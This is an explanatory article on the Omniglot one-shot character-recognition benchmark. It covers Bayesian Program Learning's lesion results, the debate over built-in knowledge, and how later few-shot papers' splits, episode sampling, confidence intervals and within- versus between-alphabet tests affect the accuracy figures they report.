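Bayesian Program Learning divides by P(I_S) because some support images are easy to draw. Without this division, a single straight line might get a high reverse score against almost any image.

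In theory, the reverse comparison adds nothing. By Bayes' rule,

P(I_T | I_S) = P(I_S | I_T) × P(I_T) / P(I_S)

P(I_T) is the same for all 20 candidates, so the forward and reverse scores would rank them the same way if BPL could calculate both exactly. But BPL considers only five programs for each image, and it may find the natural way to draw a character in one image and miss it in the other. Scoring in both directions gives BPL a second chance to find it, but requires 200 refits for every test image (20 candidates × five programs × two directions).

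Lake and colleagues chose the two-way rule because it did better in pilot runs. The supplement does not give the error rates from those runs or identify the characters used. The rule does not help every model. It raised the error rate from 18.2% to 31.8% for the 2013 version that could not alter its strokes.

### Which parts of BPL matter?

To find out why BPL worked, its developers changed or disabled parts of it and repeated the test. They called these changes "lesions", a term from neuroscience, where researchers study brain damage to learn what the damaged area normally does. For comparison, the table also includes the 2013 version with rigid strokes.

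| Version | Change | Error rate | Errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL (2015) | None | 3.3% | 13 |
| No learned preferences about types | All stroke shapes, sizes and starting positions equally probable; only independent relations | 3.5% | 14 |
| Too much variation | Variation between drawings set to three times its learned value | 11.0% | 44 |
| No composition | One continuous curve instead of separate strokes | 14.0% | 56 |
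| Rigid strokes (2013) | Drawings differ only in size, position, blur and pixel errors | 18.2% | 73 |

Both of the larger 2015 lesions clearly increased errors, since chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 30 or 40. But the difference between 44 and 56 errors would arise by chance about one time in five, even if all the trials were independent, so the test does not show which lesion did more damage.

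Lake and colleagues describe the version with too much variation as lacking "learning to learn" for tokens. BPL penalises a change of size d by d²/2σ², where σ is the usual amount of variation. Tripling σ cuts the penalty to a ninth, so a T can turn into a Γ with little penalty. The rigid version, by contrast, could not accommodate a crooked stem at all. BPL therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how much people's drawings vary.

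Lake and colleagues got the 11.0% by replacing the learned values with deliberately bad ones, so it does not show that BPL has to learn this estimate from 30 alphabets. Sensible values guessed by a researcher after looking at a few dozen drawings might have worked almost as well as the learned ones, but Lake and colleagues report no version that uses such guesses.

The lesion to composition is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. The model had to draw every character as one long curve, without lifting the pen. It also lost the primitives and the relations, and it used a different method to generate shapes. Any of these changes could have caused some of the 56 errors. The result does show that modelling pen movements is not enough for good performance, since this version still did so and performed about as well as the ordinary convolutional network, which made 54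 errors.

The most informative result may be the 3.5% error rate, which appears only in the supplement. The version of BPL that produced it had no preference for familiar shapes or starting positions. It could record where on the page the stem of a T begins, but not that the stem begins on the bar. It made one more error than the full model. Lake and colleagues concluded that neither familiar parts nor explicit relations were critical for classification, and that "a more general notion of bottom-up parts" might be enough. The learned preferences mattered more when BPL had to invent new characters.

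This result also suggests that the pen recordings helped BPL less than one might expect, because the preferences that this lesion removed contained most of what BPL had learned directly from them. The recordings still had some influence, since the lesioned model kept the usual numbers of strokes and sub-strokes, the ink settings and the estimates of variation. Those estimates came from programs that BPL had fitted using its primitives. A cleaner test would train the whole model without recordings.

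The explanation that Lake and colleagues emphasise most for BPL's lead over neural networks is that it models the process that causes the image. None of the lesions tests this, because every version in the table still models an image as pen strokes. Their evidence that causality matters is that BPL outperformed the networks, but BPL also differed from them in its training data, its search procedure and, in some cases, the resolution of its images.

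### The dispute over built-in knowledge

*Building machines that learn and think like people*, a 2017 article by Lake, Ullman and colleagues, argued that human-like AI should build causal models of the world, make new concepts out of familiar parts, and use past learning to learn faster. BPL was one of its examples. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with comments from other researchers, several of whom accepted much of the argument but doubted that BPL was a good guide to building such AI.

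*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of a group at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The group agreed that intelligence depends on rich internal models, but wanted machines to learn them with as little human design as possible. Lake and colleagues had worked out for themselves that characters consist of strokes, but the group doubted that anyone could write down an equally detailed model of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

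Botvinick and colleagues offered a neural network by Danilo Rezende and others as an alternative. It could generate plausible new examples of an Omniglot character after seeing just one. Lake and colleagues had objected that this network needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL depends on training too, in the form of its designers' experience, because a person who had never seen anyone write would not have thought of strokes. They also pointed out that the same network could learn to generate faces without a change in design, which BPL cannot do.

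The designers' experience affects how to read the 2015 comparison. BPL and the networks trained on the same 964 characters, but BPL began with much more information about what a character is. The networks also included some human design. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that an object remains the same when it moves across the picture. They consider this acceptable because it applies to nearly all images, while strokes apply to very few. But the Rezende network succeeded at drawing characters, which does not show that a general method could match BPL's error rate on the 400 classification trials.

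In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues asked where people get this knowledge. Lake and colleagues use the term "start-up software" for abilities present early in a child's development. According to Hansen and colleagues, the modeller can choose start-up software to suit the Omniglot task. Evolution might explain some inborn abilities, but it is not a plausible explanation for ones specific to writing, which was invented too recently. Hansen and colleagues also doubted that BPL's method of searching through combinations of parts would work in less restricted settings.

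Much of BPL's built-in knowledge is not specific to writing, which weakens this objection. People also use strokes, pauses and joins when they draw pictures or scratch marks in sand, and a child could learn about them long before learning any letters. Lake and colleagues would still have to explain how the child learns about them, because BPL does not explain this.

Hansen and colleagues preferred meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small classification problems and gradually learns to solve new ones from a few examples. Its prior knowledge comes from training rather than from a designer. They conceded that this only roughly resembles human experience, because people probably spend little of their lives on explicit one-shot classification.

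Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, questioned whether recognising something requires a model of how it came about. A person can recognise a living cat, a cartoon cat, a marble cat and a cloud shaped like a cat, although different processes produced them and the person may know little about sculpture or clouds. Children learn to recognise letters well before they can write them properly. Davis and Marcus therefore doubted that such models are necessary even for letters, though they allowed that Chinese might be a partial exception, because practising drawing its characters is an effective way to memorise them.

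The example of the cat is a strong argument against extending BPL's approach to all objects. The example of children is weaker, because a child may understand that a T consists of two lines and still lack the control to draw them neatly. BPL's programs do not describe muscle movements either, and Lake and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a hand, a foot or a skywriting aeroplane could carry them out. Still, the argument shows that BPL's low error rate is not evidence that people must use the same method.

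Lake and colleagues were less committed to built-in knowledge than some of this criticism implies. In the 2017 article, they took no position on whether people are born with the abilities they describe or learn them early in life. In 2015 they had written that BPL's causal representations were "prewired" but that a more elaborate model might learn them, and in 2013 that a neural network with a similar structure might do better on their tasks. Both sides thus agreed that one-shot learning needs a great deal of prior knowledge, but disagreed about whether researchers should supply it by hand while they study how it works or concentrate from the start on systems that acquire it.

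The BPL baseline for Omniglot is a specialised model of handwriting, not a general learner. Lake and colleagues suggest that its principles could apply to speech, with phonemes and syllables in place of sub-strokes and strokes, but someone would have to design that model. If a neural network learns only from images, without BPL's pen recordings, and makes fewer than 13 errors on the original trials, it has outperformed a system built for pen-drawn characters. A network that makes more errors may still be the better general learner if, like Rezende's, it can also learn about faces.

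## How do the few-shot episodes used since 2016 work?

For most Omniglot scores published since 2016, researchers generate hundreds or thousands of small classification problems at random from a pool of test characters, rather than using the 400 fixed trials that people and BPL took. Each problem, called an episode, has N characters, K support images of each, and some test images to match to those characters.

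Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues made this procedure standard in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). They pooled the 1,623 characters, trained on 1,200 and tested on the other 423. For each episode they picked five or 20 test characters (N) at random, "independent of alphabet", with one or five labelled examples of each (K). This between-alphabet test is generally easier than telling apart 20 characters from one script.

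Vinyals and colleagues also used class augmentation, which means they rotated characters by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character. This turns 1,200 training characters into 4,800 classes. They took both the rotations and the figure of 1,200 from an earlier paper by Adam Santoro and others.

Their own main idea was that training should resemble the test, so they trained their network on episodes too. The convolutional network in the 2015 comparison had learned to recognise a fixed set of 964 characters. In episodes, "candidate three" is a different character each time, so a network cannot succeed by memorising characters and has to learn to compare drawings.

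### Which characters are in the test?

A split into 1,200 training and 423 test characters could keep alphabets whole or divide each alphabet's letters between the two sets. The best evidence of which was done is the list of test classes that Snell (2017) released with the code for *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. It begins with characters 42 to 45 of Gurmukhi, then includes all of Kannada, Keble, Malayalam and the later alphabets. Someone seems to have listed the official background set first, then the evaluation alphabets in alphabetical order, and split the list after 1,200 characters, partway through Gurmukhi. A model therefore trains on most of the Gurmukhi letters and is tested on the last four, but the other test alphabets are new to it.

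The official background set has 964 characters, so a training set of 1,200 must include at least 236 from the official evaluation set. Some of these may appear in the original 400 trials, in which case developers would have to retrain the model without them before they could fairly compare it with BPL.

The list also shows that every test character appears in all four orientations, and the accompanying paper, *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017), confirms that the test included rotated classes. The test pool therefore has 1,692 classes, but still only 8,460 drawings. If classes are picked at random, about 29% of 20-way episodes and about 2% of five-way episodes will contain the same character in two orientations. This does no harm for most characters, but nobody could reliably tell a circle from the same circle turned by 90 degrees.

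Other researchers have interpreted the split differently or changed it. *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) describes 1,200 characters for training and 423 for testing as the most common division. *Alignment Based Matching Networks for One-Shot Classification and Open-Set Recognition* (2019) keeps the 1,200 but tests on only 300 characters, leaving 123 for validation (checks made while developing a model). The *Omniglot* documentation page for Torchmeta, a few-shot learning library, takes 172 validation characters out of the 1,200 instead. In *Where to Bind Matters*, Money, Penchala and colleagues (2026) merged both official sets and divided the characters at random, so letters from one alphabet can be on both sides of the split.

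| Split | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 964 | – | 659 |
| Vinyals and colleagues | 1,200 | – | 423 |
| Torchmeta | 1,028 | 172 | 423 |
| *Alignment Based Matching Networks* | 1,200 | 123 | 300 |
| Money and colleagues | 1,298 | 163 | 162 |

Software libraries also differ in what they call the Omniglot test set. In TensorFlow's copy it is the official 659 characters, while in Torchmeta it is the 423 characters by default. Torchmeta adds rotated classes only on request. Two researchers who report accuracy "on the Omniglot test set" may therefore have used different characters in different orientations.

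### Scoring one episode by hand

Suppose a five-way one-shot episode, drawn from Snell's list, contains these classes:

- **A:** Kannada character 7, upright
- **B:** Keble character 3, turned by 90 degrees
- **C:** Malayalam character 12, upright
- **D:** Manipuri character 20, turned by 270 degrees
- **E:** Gurmukhi character 43, turned by 180 degrees

For each class, the experimenter picks one of the 20 drawings as the support image and, say, five of the other 19 as test images. With five classes, that makes five support images and 25 test images. Unlike in the original test, the support images can be drawn by different people.

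A prototypical network, introduced by Snell and colleagues, first converts every image into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that describes it. The 28-by-28-pixel image passes through four blocks of the same design. Each block applies 64 small filters, rescales the results, replaces negative values with zero and halves the grid's width and height, rounding down. The grid shrinks from 28 squares across to 14, 7, 3 and finally 1, which leaves one number per filter.

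The network then measures the distance from the test image's embedding to each support image's embedding, and turns the distances into probabilities with a formula called a softmax:

p(class k) = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

Here d_k is the squared distance to class k, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. For a simple example, suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of 64, the test image is at (1, 2), and the support images are at the made-up positions below.

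| Class | Support embedding | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 1 | 93.5% |
| B | (1, 0) | 4 | 4.7% |
| C | (3, 1) | 5 | 1.7% |
| D | (−1, 4) | 8 | 0.1% |
| E | (4, 4) | 13 | less than 0.01% |

The network chooses A. It would have chosen A without the softmax, because the nearest support image always gets the highest probability. The softmax matters during training, when the network adjusts its filters to reduce −log p for the correct class. This penalty is 0.07 if A is correct and 3.07 if B is correct. If B is correct, the network changes its filters to bring drawings like the query and B closer together. Over many episodes, it learns to place drawings of the same character near each other, including characters that were not in its training set. Its filters stay fixed during the test.

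With five support images per class, the network averages their embeddings and measures the distance to the average, which Snell and colleagues call the prototype. Using five images instead of one raised 20-way accuracy on Omniglot from 96.0% to 98.9%. They also found that training on episodes with more classes than the test episodes helped, and used 60 classes per training episode.

### How do Matching Networks and MAML differ?

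Matching Networks, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, compare embeddings by the angle between them (cosine similarity) instead of the distance. Each support image gets a weight from a softmax over these similarities, and the weights for each class are added to give its probability. With one support image per class, there is nothing to add or average, so the basic method differs from a prototypical network only in its measure of similarity. Matching Networks reached 93.8% accuracy in the 20-way one-shot test, and prototypical networks reached 96.0%. Averaging into prototypes cannot explain that gap, so the distance measure and the 60-class training episodes are more likely reasons.

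MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 method by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, changes the network's weights for every episode. Tiwari, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections*, describe it as two loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and adjusts them to fit the support images, φ = θ − α∇L_support(θ), where L measures the network's errors and α is the step size. The outer loop measures how well the adjusted weights φ classify the episode's test images, then changes θ so that the same adjustment works better in later episodes. MAML thus learns starting weights from which a few small steps are enough to learn new characters. A "first-order" version needs less computation because it ignores how φ depends on θ when updating θ, which avoids calculating second derivatives.

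### What does the margin of error cover?

There are about 110 billion ways to choose five characters from 423, so researchers test a random sample of episodes and report the average accuracy. Many add a 95% confidence interval,

average ± 1.96 × s/√E,

where E is the number of episodes and s is the standard deviation of their accuracies. If s is 2.2 percentage points, 1,000 episodes give a margin of ±0.14 points, and 10,000 give ±0.04. A researcher can make the margin as small as desired by leaving the computer running.

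However, running more episodes does not add new drawings. In the 20-way one-shot test with five test images per class, 1,000 episodes use 120,000 images. The test set has only 8,460 drawings, so each appears about 14 times on average, sometimes rotated. If two of the 423 characters look almost alike, running more episodes will measure more precisely how often a model confuses them, but it will not show whether another set of 423 characters would have contained fewer such pairs.

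Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, call the usual margin a "closed" confidence interval, because it describes the results expected from repeating the experiment on the same data. For an "open" interval, which also accounts for the choice of data, they generated episodes without using any image twice. They tested two large image models, CLIP and DINO, on five-way five-shot episodes from the 13,180 images of the official evaluation set. A simple classifier labelled the test images using each model's embeddings.

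| Model | 600 episodes, images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.55% ± 0.49 | 91.04% ± 0.89 |
| DINO | 93.67% ± 0.38 | 94.12% ± 0.79 |

The open intervals are about twice as wide. Each episode used 100 images, with five support images and 15 test images from each class, so the dataset could supply only about 131 episodes without overlap. By the formula above, reducing the number of episodes from 600 to 131 widens an interval by a factor of √(600/131), or about 2.1, which is enough to account for the difference. The usual margin is too small mainly because it is calculated as if the 600 overlapping episodes were independent.

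Even the open interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new scripts. It accounts for the choice of characters, because each episode used all 20 drawings of its characters and so no character appeared in two episodes. But the characters come from only 20 alphabets, which raises the same problem as the ten alphabets in the original test.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend giving two models the same episodes and calculating the difference between their scores on each episode. A difficult episode usually lowers both scores, so the differences vary less than the scores do. On a set of traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If both scores vary equally, pairing them would make the interval for the difference about 43% narrower. Across nine datasets, pairing gave a clear winner in 94 of 135 comparisons, against 57 when the researchers compared open intervals.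 Pairing requires researchers to save and publish the result of every episode, but most papers give only an average. Neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Snell and colleagues gave an interval for their main Omniglot results.

### Can a five-way score be converted into a 20-way score?

Snell and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy with five candidates and 96.0% with 20. A test image has four wrong candidates to avoid in the first case and 19 in the second. A simple way to convert the score is to assume that every wrong candidate has the same small, independent chance of beating the right one. If the network avoids each wrong candidate with probability q, its five-way accuracy is q⁴ and its 20-way accuracy is q¹⁹. Therefore

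20-way accuracy = (five-way accuracy)^(19/4)

For 98.8%, this conversion gives 94.4%, or a 5.6% error rate, while the network's actual error rate was 4.0%. The conversion is much less accurate for weaker models. The table includes two results from *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022). *OmniPrint* introduced artificial character datasets of increasing difficulty to replace Omniglot.

| Model and dataset | Five-way | 20-way by the formula | 20-way reported |
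|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, Omniglot | 98.8% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Matching Network, Omniglot | 98.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Raw pixels, Omniglot | 41.7% | 1.6% | 26.7% |
| Prototypical network, easiest OmniPrint set | 97.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Prototypical network, hardest OmniPrint set | 61.5% | 9.9% | 35.2% |

For raw pixels, the formula gives a lower accuracy than the 5% expected from random guessing. It fails because test images differ in difficulty. A clear drawing may be classified correctly however many wrong candidates there are, while a poor one may already be misclassified with the first four, and adding 15 more cannot lower accuracy on that image any further. If q varies from image to image, the formula always underestimates accuracy, because the average of numbers raised to a power above one is at least as large as their average raised to the same power.

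The prototypical network's two scores would fit exactly if, for about 6% of test images, each wrong candidate had a 5% chance of scoring above the right one, and all other images were always classified correctly. Many other patterns of error would also fit, and a five-way score cannot distinguish between them. Models with the same five-way accuracy can therefore have different 20-way accuracies, so the only way to find a model's 20-way score is to run the 20-way test.

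Changing N can also affect how methods compare. On the second-easiest OmniPrint dataset, MAML was 1.3 points ahead of a prototypical network when there were five candidates, but the two were nearly equal when there were 20.

### How can test images inform one another?

In the original test, people and BPL judged each image separately. In an episode, a program usually receives all the test images together, and it can learn something from the group even if nobody designed it to.

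This can happen through batch normalisation, the rescaling step in both Matching Networks and prototypical networks. Each filter produces a value h for an image, and the network replaces it with (h − m)/s, where m and s are the average and standard deviation over a batch of images. During training, m and s come from the current batch. During a test, the program can either use values stored from training, so a test image gets the same embedding whatever else is in the episode, or calculate new ones from the test images.

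Suppose one filter responds to closed loops and gives a test image a value of 6. In a batch with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the rescaled value is +1. If most of the other characters have large loops, the average might be 8, and with the same standard deviation the image would get −1. The image's embedding therefore depends on the other test images. This can help the network, because if all five candidates have loops, a loop doesn't help tell them apart, and subtracting the episode's average leaves the differences that do. Episodes also normally contain equal numbers of test images from each class, so each candidate class has equal weight in the average.

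The size of this effect depends on the model. If a paper mentions only "batch normalisation", readers cannot tell which averages the model used. A researcher can check by presenting the test images one at a time and seeing whether any answers change.

Some methods use the other test images on purpose. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* reports Liu and others' results for a variant of prototypical networks with and without this extra information. Five-way one-shot accuracy rose from 98.70% to 99.80% with one network design, removing most of the remaining errors, but only from 99.02% to 99.08% with a larger network. Using the unlabelled test images is legitimate when they arrive in groups in a real task, as when someone scans a whole page of an unfamiliar script. But the result is not comparable with that of a person or program that must judge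 each image alone.

### What can a saturated test still show?

Accuracy in the 20-way one-shot test rose quickly after Matching Networks reached 93.8% in 2016. MAML and prototypical networks reached about 96% in 2017, and Lake and colleagues list two other networks, from 2017 and 2018, at about 97.5%. Relation networks, which learn their own measure of similarity, reached 97.6% in 2018. The highest 20-way figure in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder* is 98.7%, from a 2022 method that records which features of an image occur together. That method reached 99.9% in the five-way test.

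With so few errors left, the test can no longer reliably distinguish between good methods. This was already a problem in 2016, when Vinyals and colleagues tried a version of their network in which the embedding of each image depended on the rest of the support set. The change made no difference on Omniglot but improved accuracy by about two points on miniImageNet, a small collection of photographs. Their networks were right less than half the time in the one-shot test on miniImageNet, so there was more room for improvement. If they had used only Omniglot, they might have concluded that the change was useless.

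Sun and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Omniglot could hardly advance the field further, but researchers still use it, often under their own conditions. In their 2026 paper, Money and colleagues tested whether a short-term memory module would help three transformers, a type of neural network now common in image recognition. Their best model scored 96.2% in the five-way one-shot test, against 95.9% without the module. The 2016 Matching Network had scored 98.1% with five candidates, but the 2026 paper used its own split, with only 162 test characters, so it is hard to say whether the new model is worse.

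The gain of 0.3 points is also too small for this test to confirm. Money and colleagues used 400 episodes with 75 test images each, or 30,000 answers per model, and reported no confidence intervals. Even if all those answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two separately tested models would be about ±0.3 points. But there are only 3,240 drawings of the test characters, and if each counts once, the margin grows to about ±0.9 points. A paired comparison might narrow it, but the advantage reversed with three or ten support images per class, and Money and colleagues call the gains "modest and inconsistent".

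The same experiment did show larger effects. Putting a memory module in every block of a second transformer cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 87.2%. Omniglot is small and quick to use, so it is still good for detecting that a new method is broken, though it cannot show which of two good methods is better.

Omniglot can also show whether a smaller network still scores well. The lightweight encoder, a much smaller network, reached 96.8% in the 20-way one-shot test, about two points below the best result. Researchers can also make the episodes harder by adding candidates. In a 60-way one-shot test, the standard prototypical network scored 82.9% and the lightweight encoder 87.8% after the same training, a gap of almost five points. With only five candidates, scores on the same drawings are nearly perfect.

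## Does it matter whether the candidates come from one alphabet?

It usually matters a lot. The people and BPL were tested within alphabets, with all 20 candidates from one script, while most later networks have been tested on the easier between-alphabet task.

Letters of one script tend to share strokes and proportions. In Gurmukhi, one of the 20 evaluation alphabets and a script used to write Punjabi, most letters hang from a horizontal line at the top and have similar heights, and many have a vertical stroke on the right. These features make a drawing easy to recognise as Gurmukhi but help little in identifying the letter. The letters for "s" and "m" are nearly the same shape, except that the top line runs right across the "s" and has a gap in the "m". In Syriac, another evaluation alphabet, "d" and "r" differ only in whether a dot sits below or above the letter.

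*Attentive Recurrent Comparators* illustrates its network with pairs of similar characters. Two of the characters have almost the same strokes and differ only in a loop, so a slightly careless drawing could erase the difference.

The original test avoided some of these pairs by favouring diverse letters. Gurmukhi has 45 letters, so a selector could easily leave out either "s" or "m". An alphabet with barely more than 20, such as Syriac, offers much less choice.

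### What does a mixed draw change?

The usual pool of 423 test characters contains 12 whole alphabets, with an average of 35 letters, and four letters of Gurmukhi. If a test image comes from a 35-letter alphabet, the average number of wrong candidates from the same script in a 20-way episode is

19 × 34/422 ≈ 1.5

In a within-alphabet test, all 19 of the other candidates come from the same alphabet as the test letter. When the candidates are drawn from a pool of mixed alphabets, the average number that do so depends to some extent on the alphabet's size. It would be 0.6 for the smallest alphabet that Hlynsson and colleagues report, which has 14 characters, and 2.4 for the largest, which has 55. If the pool also includes rotated copies as separate classes, an average of only about 0.4 candidates will share both the script and the orientation of a letter from a 35-letter alphabet.

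Characters that look alike therefore rarely appear in the same trial when the candidates come from the mixed pool. If the test image is a Syriac "d", the similar-looking "r" will be among 19 randomly chosen wrong candidates about 4.5% of the time in the mixed pool, but almost 90% of the time if all the candidates are Syriac.

A mixed draw also lets a model use the style of an alphabet as a clue. Suppose a program could recognise every alphabet but could not tell apart any two characters from the same one. It would rule out candidates from other alphabets and guess among the rest. With 12 alphabets of equal size, 20 random characters come from about ten alphabets on average, so this program would get about 50% of answers right in a 20-way test. In a five-way test it would get about 85%. If all the candidates came from one alphabet, it would do no better than random guessing, which gets 5%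 right in a 20-way test and 20% in a five-way test.

No real program can identify every script from one drawing, so these figures are an upper limit on how much the clue alone can help. But scripts have styles that people and networks can learn. Lake and colleagues describe another Omniglot task in which people saw a few characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and invented new ones that might belong to it. *The Variational Homoencoder* (Hewitt, Nye and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network with a separate layer for what the characters of an alphabet have in common. Given a few characters from a new alphabet, the network could generate others in a similar style.

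In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) went back to drawing each Omniglot task from one alphabet because they considered mixed draws too easy for modern methods. They were also concerned that a good average can hide very poor results on a few tasks, so they designed their version of MAML to reduce the error on the hardest training task instead of the average error.

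### How large is the gap without any training?

Comparing a network's two scores is difficult if its training also changed. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) avoids this problem because its method learns from no background characters. The method describes the ink in each drawing as ten overlapping clusters and uses them to generate a fuller version of the character. It then picks the candidate whose fuller version overlaps best with that of the test image.

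Zou and Kurtz used a validation set to choose two settings, the number of clusters and the penalty for ink that does not match. Otherwise, the method has no prior training in either test. They ran 1,000 trials of each kind and also tried a simple distance measure, the average distance between corresponding points in two drawings.

| Test | Method | Accuracy, mixed alphabets | Accuracy, one alphabet |
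|---|---|---|---|
| 20-way | Gaussian prototypes | 84.2% | 71.0% |
| 20-way | Simple distance | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| Five-way | Gaussian prototypes | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| Five-way | Simple distance | 34.5% | 31.2% |

With Gaussian prototypes, the error rate rose when the candidates came from a single alphabet, from 15.8% to 29.0% in the 20-way test and from 4.9% to 13.4% in the five-way test. If the trials are independent, the margins of error for these increases are about ±3.6 and ±2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. The simple distance measure also did clearly worse within alphabets in the 20-way test, but its five-way gap of 3.3 points could be due to chance.

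Four wrong candidates from the same alphabet caused almost as many errors (13.4%) as 19 from mixed alphabets (15.8%). A paper that reports "20-way" accuracy without saying where the candidates came from therefore omits a detail about as important as the number of candidates.

For this method at least, general resemblance among a script's letters seems to matter more than a few nearly identical pairs. If each letter had only one close look-alike, going from four wrong candidates to 19 would make the look-alike 4.75 times as likely to appear, and errors would rise by about the same factor. Within alphabets, they rose by a factor of only 2.2. Many of the misclassified drawings must have resembled several letters of their script, so that even four wrong candidates often included one similar enough to be chosen.

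*Attentive Recurrent Comparators* lists another untrained method, which chooses the nearest stored image, with 26.7% accuracy across alphabets and 21.7% within them. This is weaker evidence because the two tests probably differed in more than whether they mixed alphabets. The first figure matches the raw-pixel result that Vinyals and colleagues got on their episodes, and the second matches the 2013 result on the original test.

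### Why is the variational homoencoder's gap harder to interpret?

Hewitt and colleagues' variational homoencoder is a network that learns to generate new drawings of a character from one or more examples. To classify a test image, it picks the support image that makes the test image most probable. In 20-way one-shot tests, its error rate was 4.8% when the candidates were drawn from across alphabets and 18.7% when they all came from one alphabet. With five support images per character, the rates were 1.2% and 9.7%.

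The network's training probably changed along with the test, so the almost fourfold increase in errors may not be entirely due to the within-alphabet test being harder. For the between-alphabet result, Hewitt and colleagues took a random sample of 1,200 characters and made new classes by rotating and reflecting them, which gave eight versions of each character and up to 9,600 classes. They also made slightly distorted copies of the drawings within each class.

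The supplement to *The Variational Homoencoder* describes a second group of models that used the official split, with no extra classes or distorted drawings. They were trained on 25 of the 30 background alphabets, and the other five were kept for validation.

The supplement presents these models as a measure of how well the network predicts images and does not link them to the 18.7% error rate. However, Hewitt and colleagues define the within-alphabet task as one with an unseen alphabet. The first group was trained on a random 1,200 of Omniglot's 1,623 characters, which would include letters from practically every alphabet, so only the second group fits this definition. Lake and colleagues also list the 18.7% result under the original background set of 964 characters, and they describe the within-alphabet task as harder "with less background training available".

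If that is right, three things changed at once: the candidates came from one alphabet instead of many, the network had far fewer training classes, and the test scripts were new to it. Each change could increase errors, so the two error rates do not show how much each contributed.

The Gaussian prototypes can't show how much of the homoencoder's 3.9-fold increase in errors came from training. Their own errors increased by a factor of 1.8 in the 20-way test, but attributing the rest of the homoencoder's increase to training assumes that using letters from one alphabet increases both methods' errors by the same factor, and there is no reason to expect that. The factor was only 1.5 for a prototypical network that Lake and colleagues retrained with rotated classes, which had 6.0% errors within alphabets and 4.0% between them.

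### How could a network do better within alphabets?

Attentive recurrent comparators, which switch back and forth between two images before scoring their similarity, are an exception. All three versions in the 2017 paper made fewer errors when the candidates came from one alphabet than when they came from several.

| Version | Error rate, mixed alphabets | Error rate, one alphabet |
|---|---|---|
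| Basic | 9.7% | 8.25% |
| With convolutional layers | 3.8% | 2.25% |
| With convolutional layers, weighing all 20 candidates together | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Chance could explain some of this. If the within-alphabet scores come from the original 400 trials, the best version made six errors, and Wilson's method gives a range of 0.7% to 3.2% for its error rate, which includes 2.5%. Taken separately, either of the other two gaps could also be due to chance. All three gaps are in the same direction, but the versions probably made many of their errors on the same drawings, so these are not three independent results.

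The two tests also used different training procedures. For the between-alphabet test, the network trained on 1,200 characters, in problems that also mixed alphabets. For the within-alphabet test, it trained on only the 964 background characters, but each problem used characters from the same alphabet. Having fewer characters should have made the within-alphabet score worse, so it cannot explain the result, but the change in training problems might. A network can do well at separating Mongolian letters from Malayalam ones using rough distinctions, but training within one script requires it to learn about loops, gaps and dots.

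The drawings could also affect the results. In the within-alphabet test, one person drew all 20 support images, so the candidates differed more in character than in handwriting. If the network was tested on the original trials, it also benefited from typical drawers and diverse letters. Between-alphabet episodes usually lack these advantages, and they may include rotated copies that nobody could tell apart.

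Another possible difference is joint assignment, in which a program labels all the test images of an episode together and assumes that each belongs to a different class. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) says that attentive recurrent comparators assume this. But the 2017 paper describes a network that compares one test image with the 20 support images, and doesn't mention using the other test images. The first two versions in the table score each support image separately, and they also did better within alphabets, so joint assignment is unlikely to be the main reason.

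The most direct check would be to give one trained network both tests, using drawings by the same people. The published scores come from networks that were trained differently and tested on different sets of characters. These scores show that a network can become very good at telling letters of one script apart, but they are poor evidence that this is the easier task.

### Is there a human score for mixed alphabets?

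There is no published human result for the between-alphabet test. Lake and colleagues tabulated results for both tests in 2019, but had a human figure only for the within-alphabet test.

The closest experiment is by Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. Nine people each did a practice run and then two scored runs. Each run had 50 drawings of five randomly chosen characters, shown one at a time. For each drawing, the participant chose a digit from 1 to 5 as its label and then saw the correct answer. The drawing disappeared, and the next one appeared two seconds later.

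People could only make an educated guess at a character's label the first time it appeared. They were right 57.3% of the time on its second appearance and 92.4% on its tenth. The network that Santoro and colleagues tested scored 82.8% and 98.1% on those appearances.

These scores mostly reflect how well people remember arbitrary labels. Participants could not look back at earlier drawings or take notes, and a person who recognised a character could still forget whether its label was 2 or 4. In the 2015 experiment, the test image and the candidates stayed on the screen together. Santoro and colleagues also tried 15 characters but could not collect enough data, because participants found the task too difficult and demotivating. Even the five-character result is imprecise, since 18 scored runs contain at most 90 second appearances.

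Claims that a model beats people on the between-alphabet test usually have to use people's 4.5% error rate from the within-alphabet test. For example, the original prototypical network's 4.0% error rate on mixed alphabets is slightly lower than that, but people would probably find the mixed test easier too. If their error rate fell in the same proportion as that of the Gaussian prototypes, it would be about 2.5%, lower than the network's.

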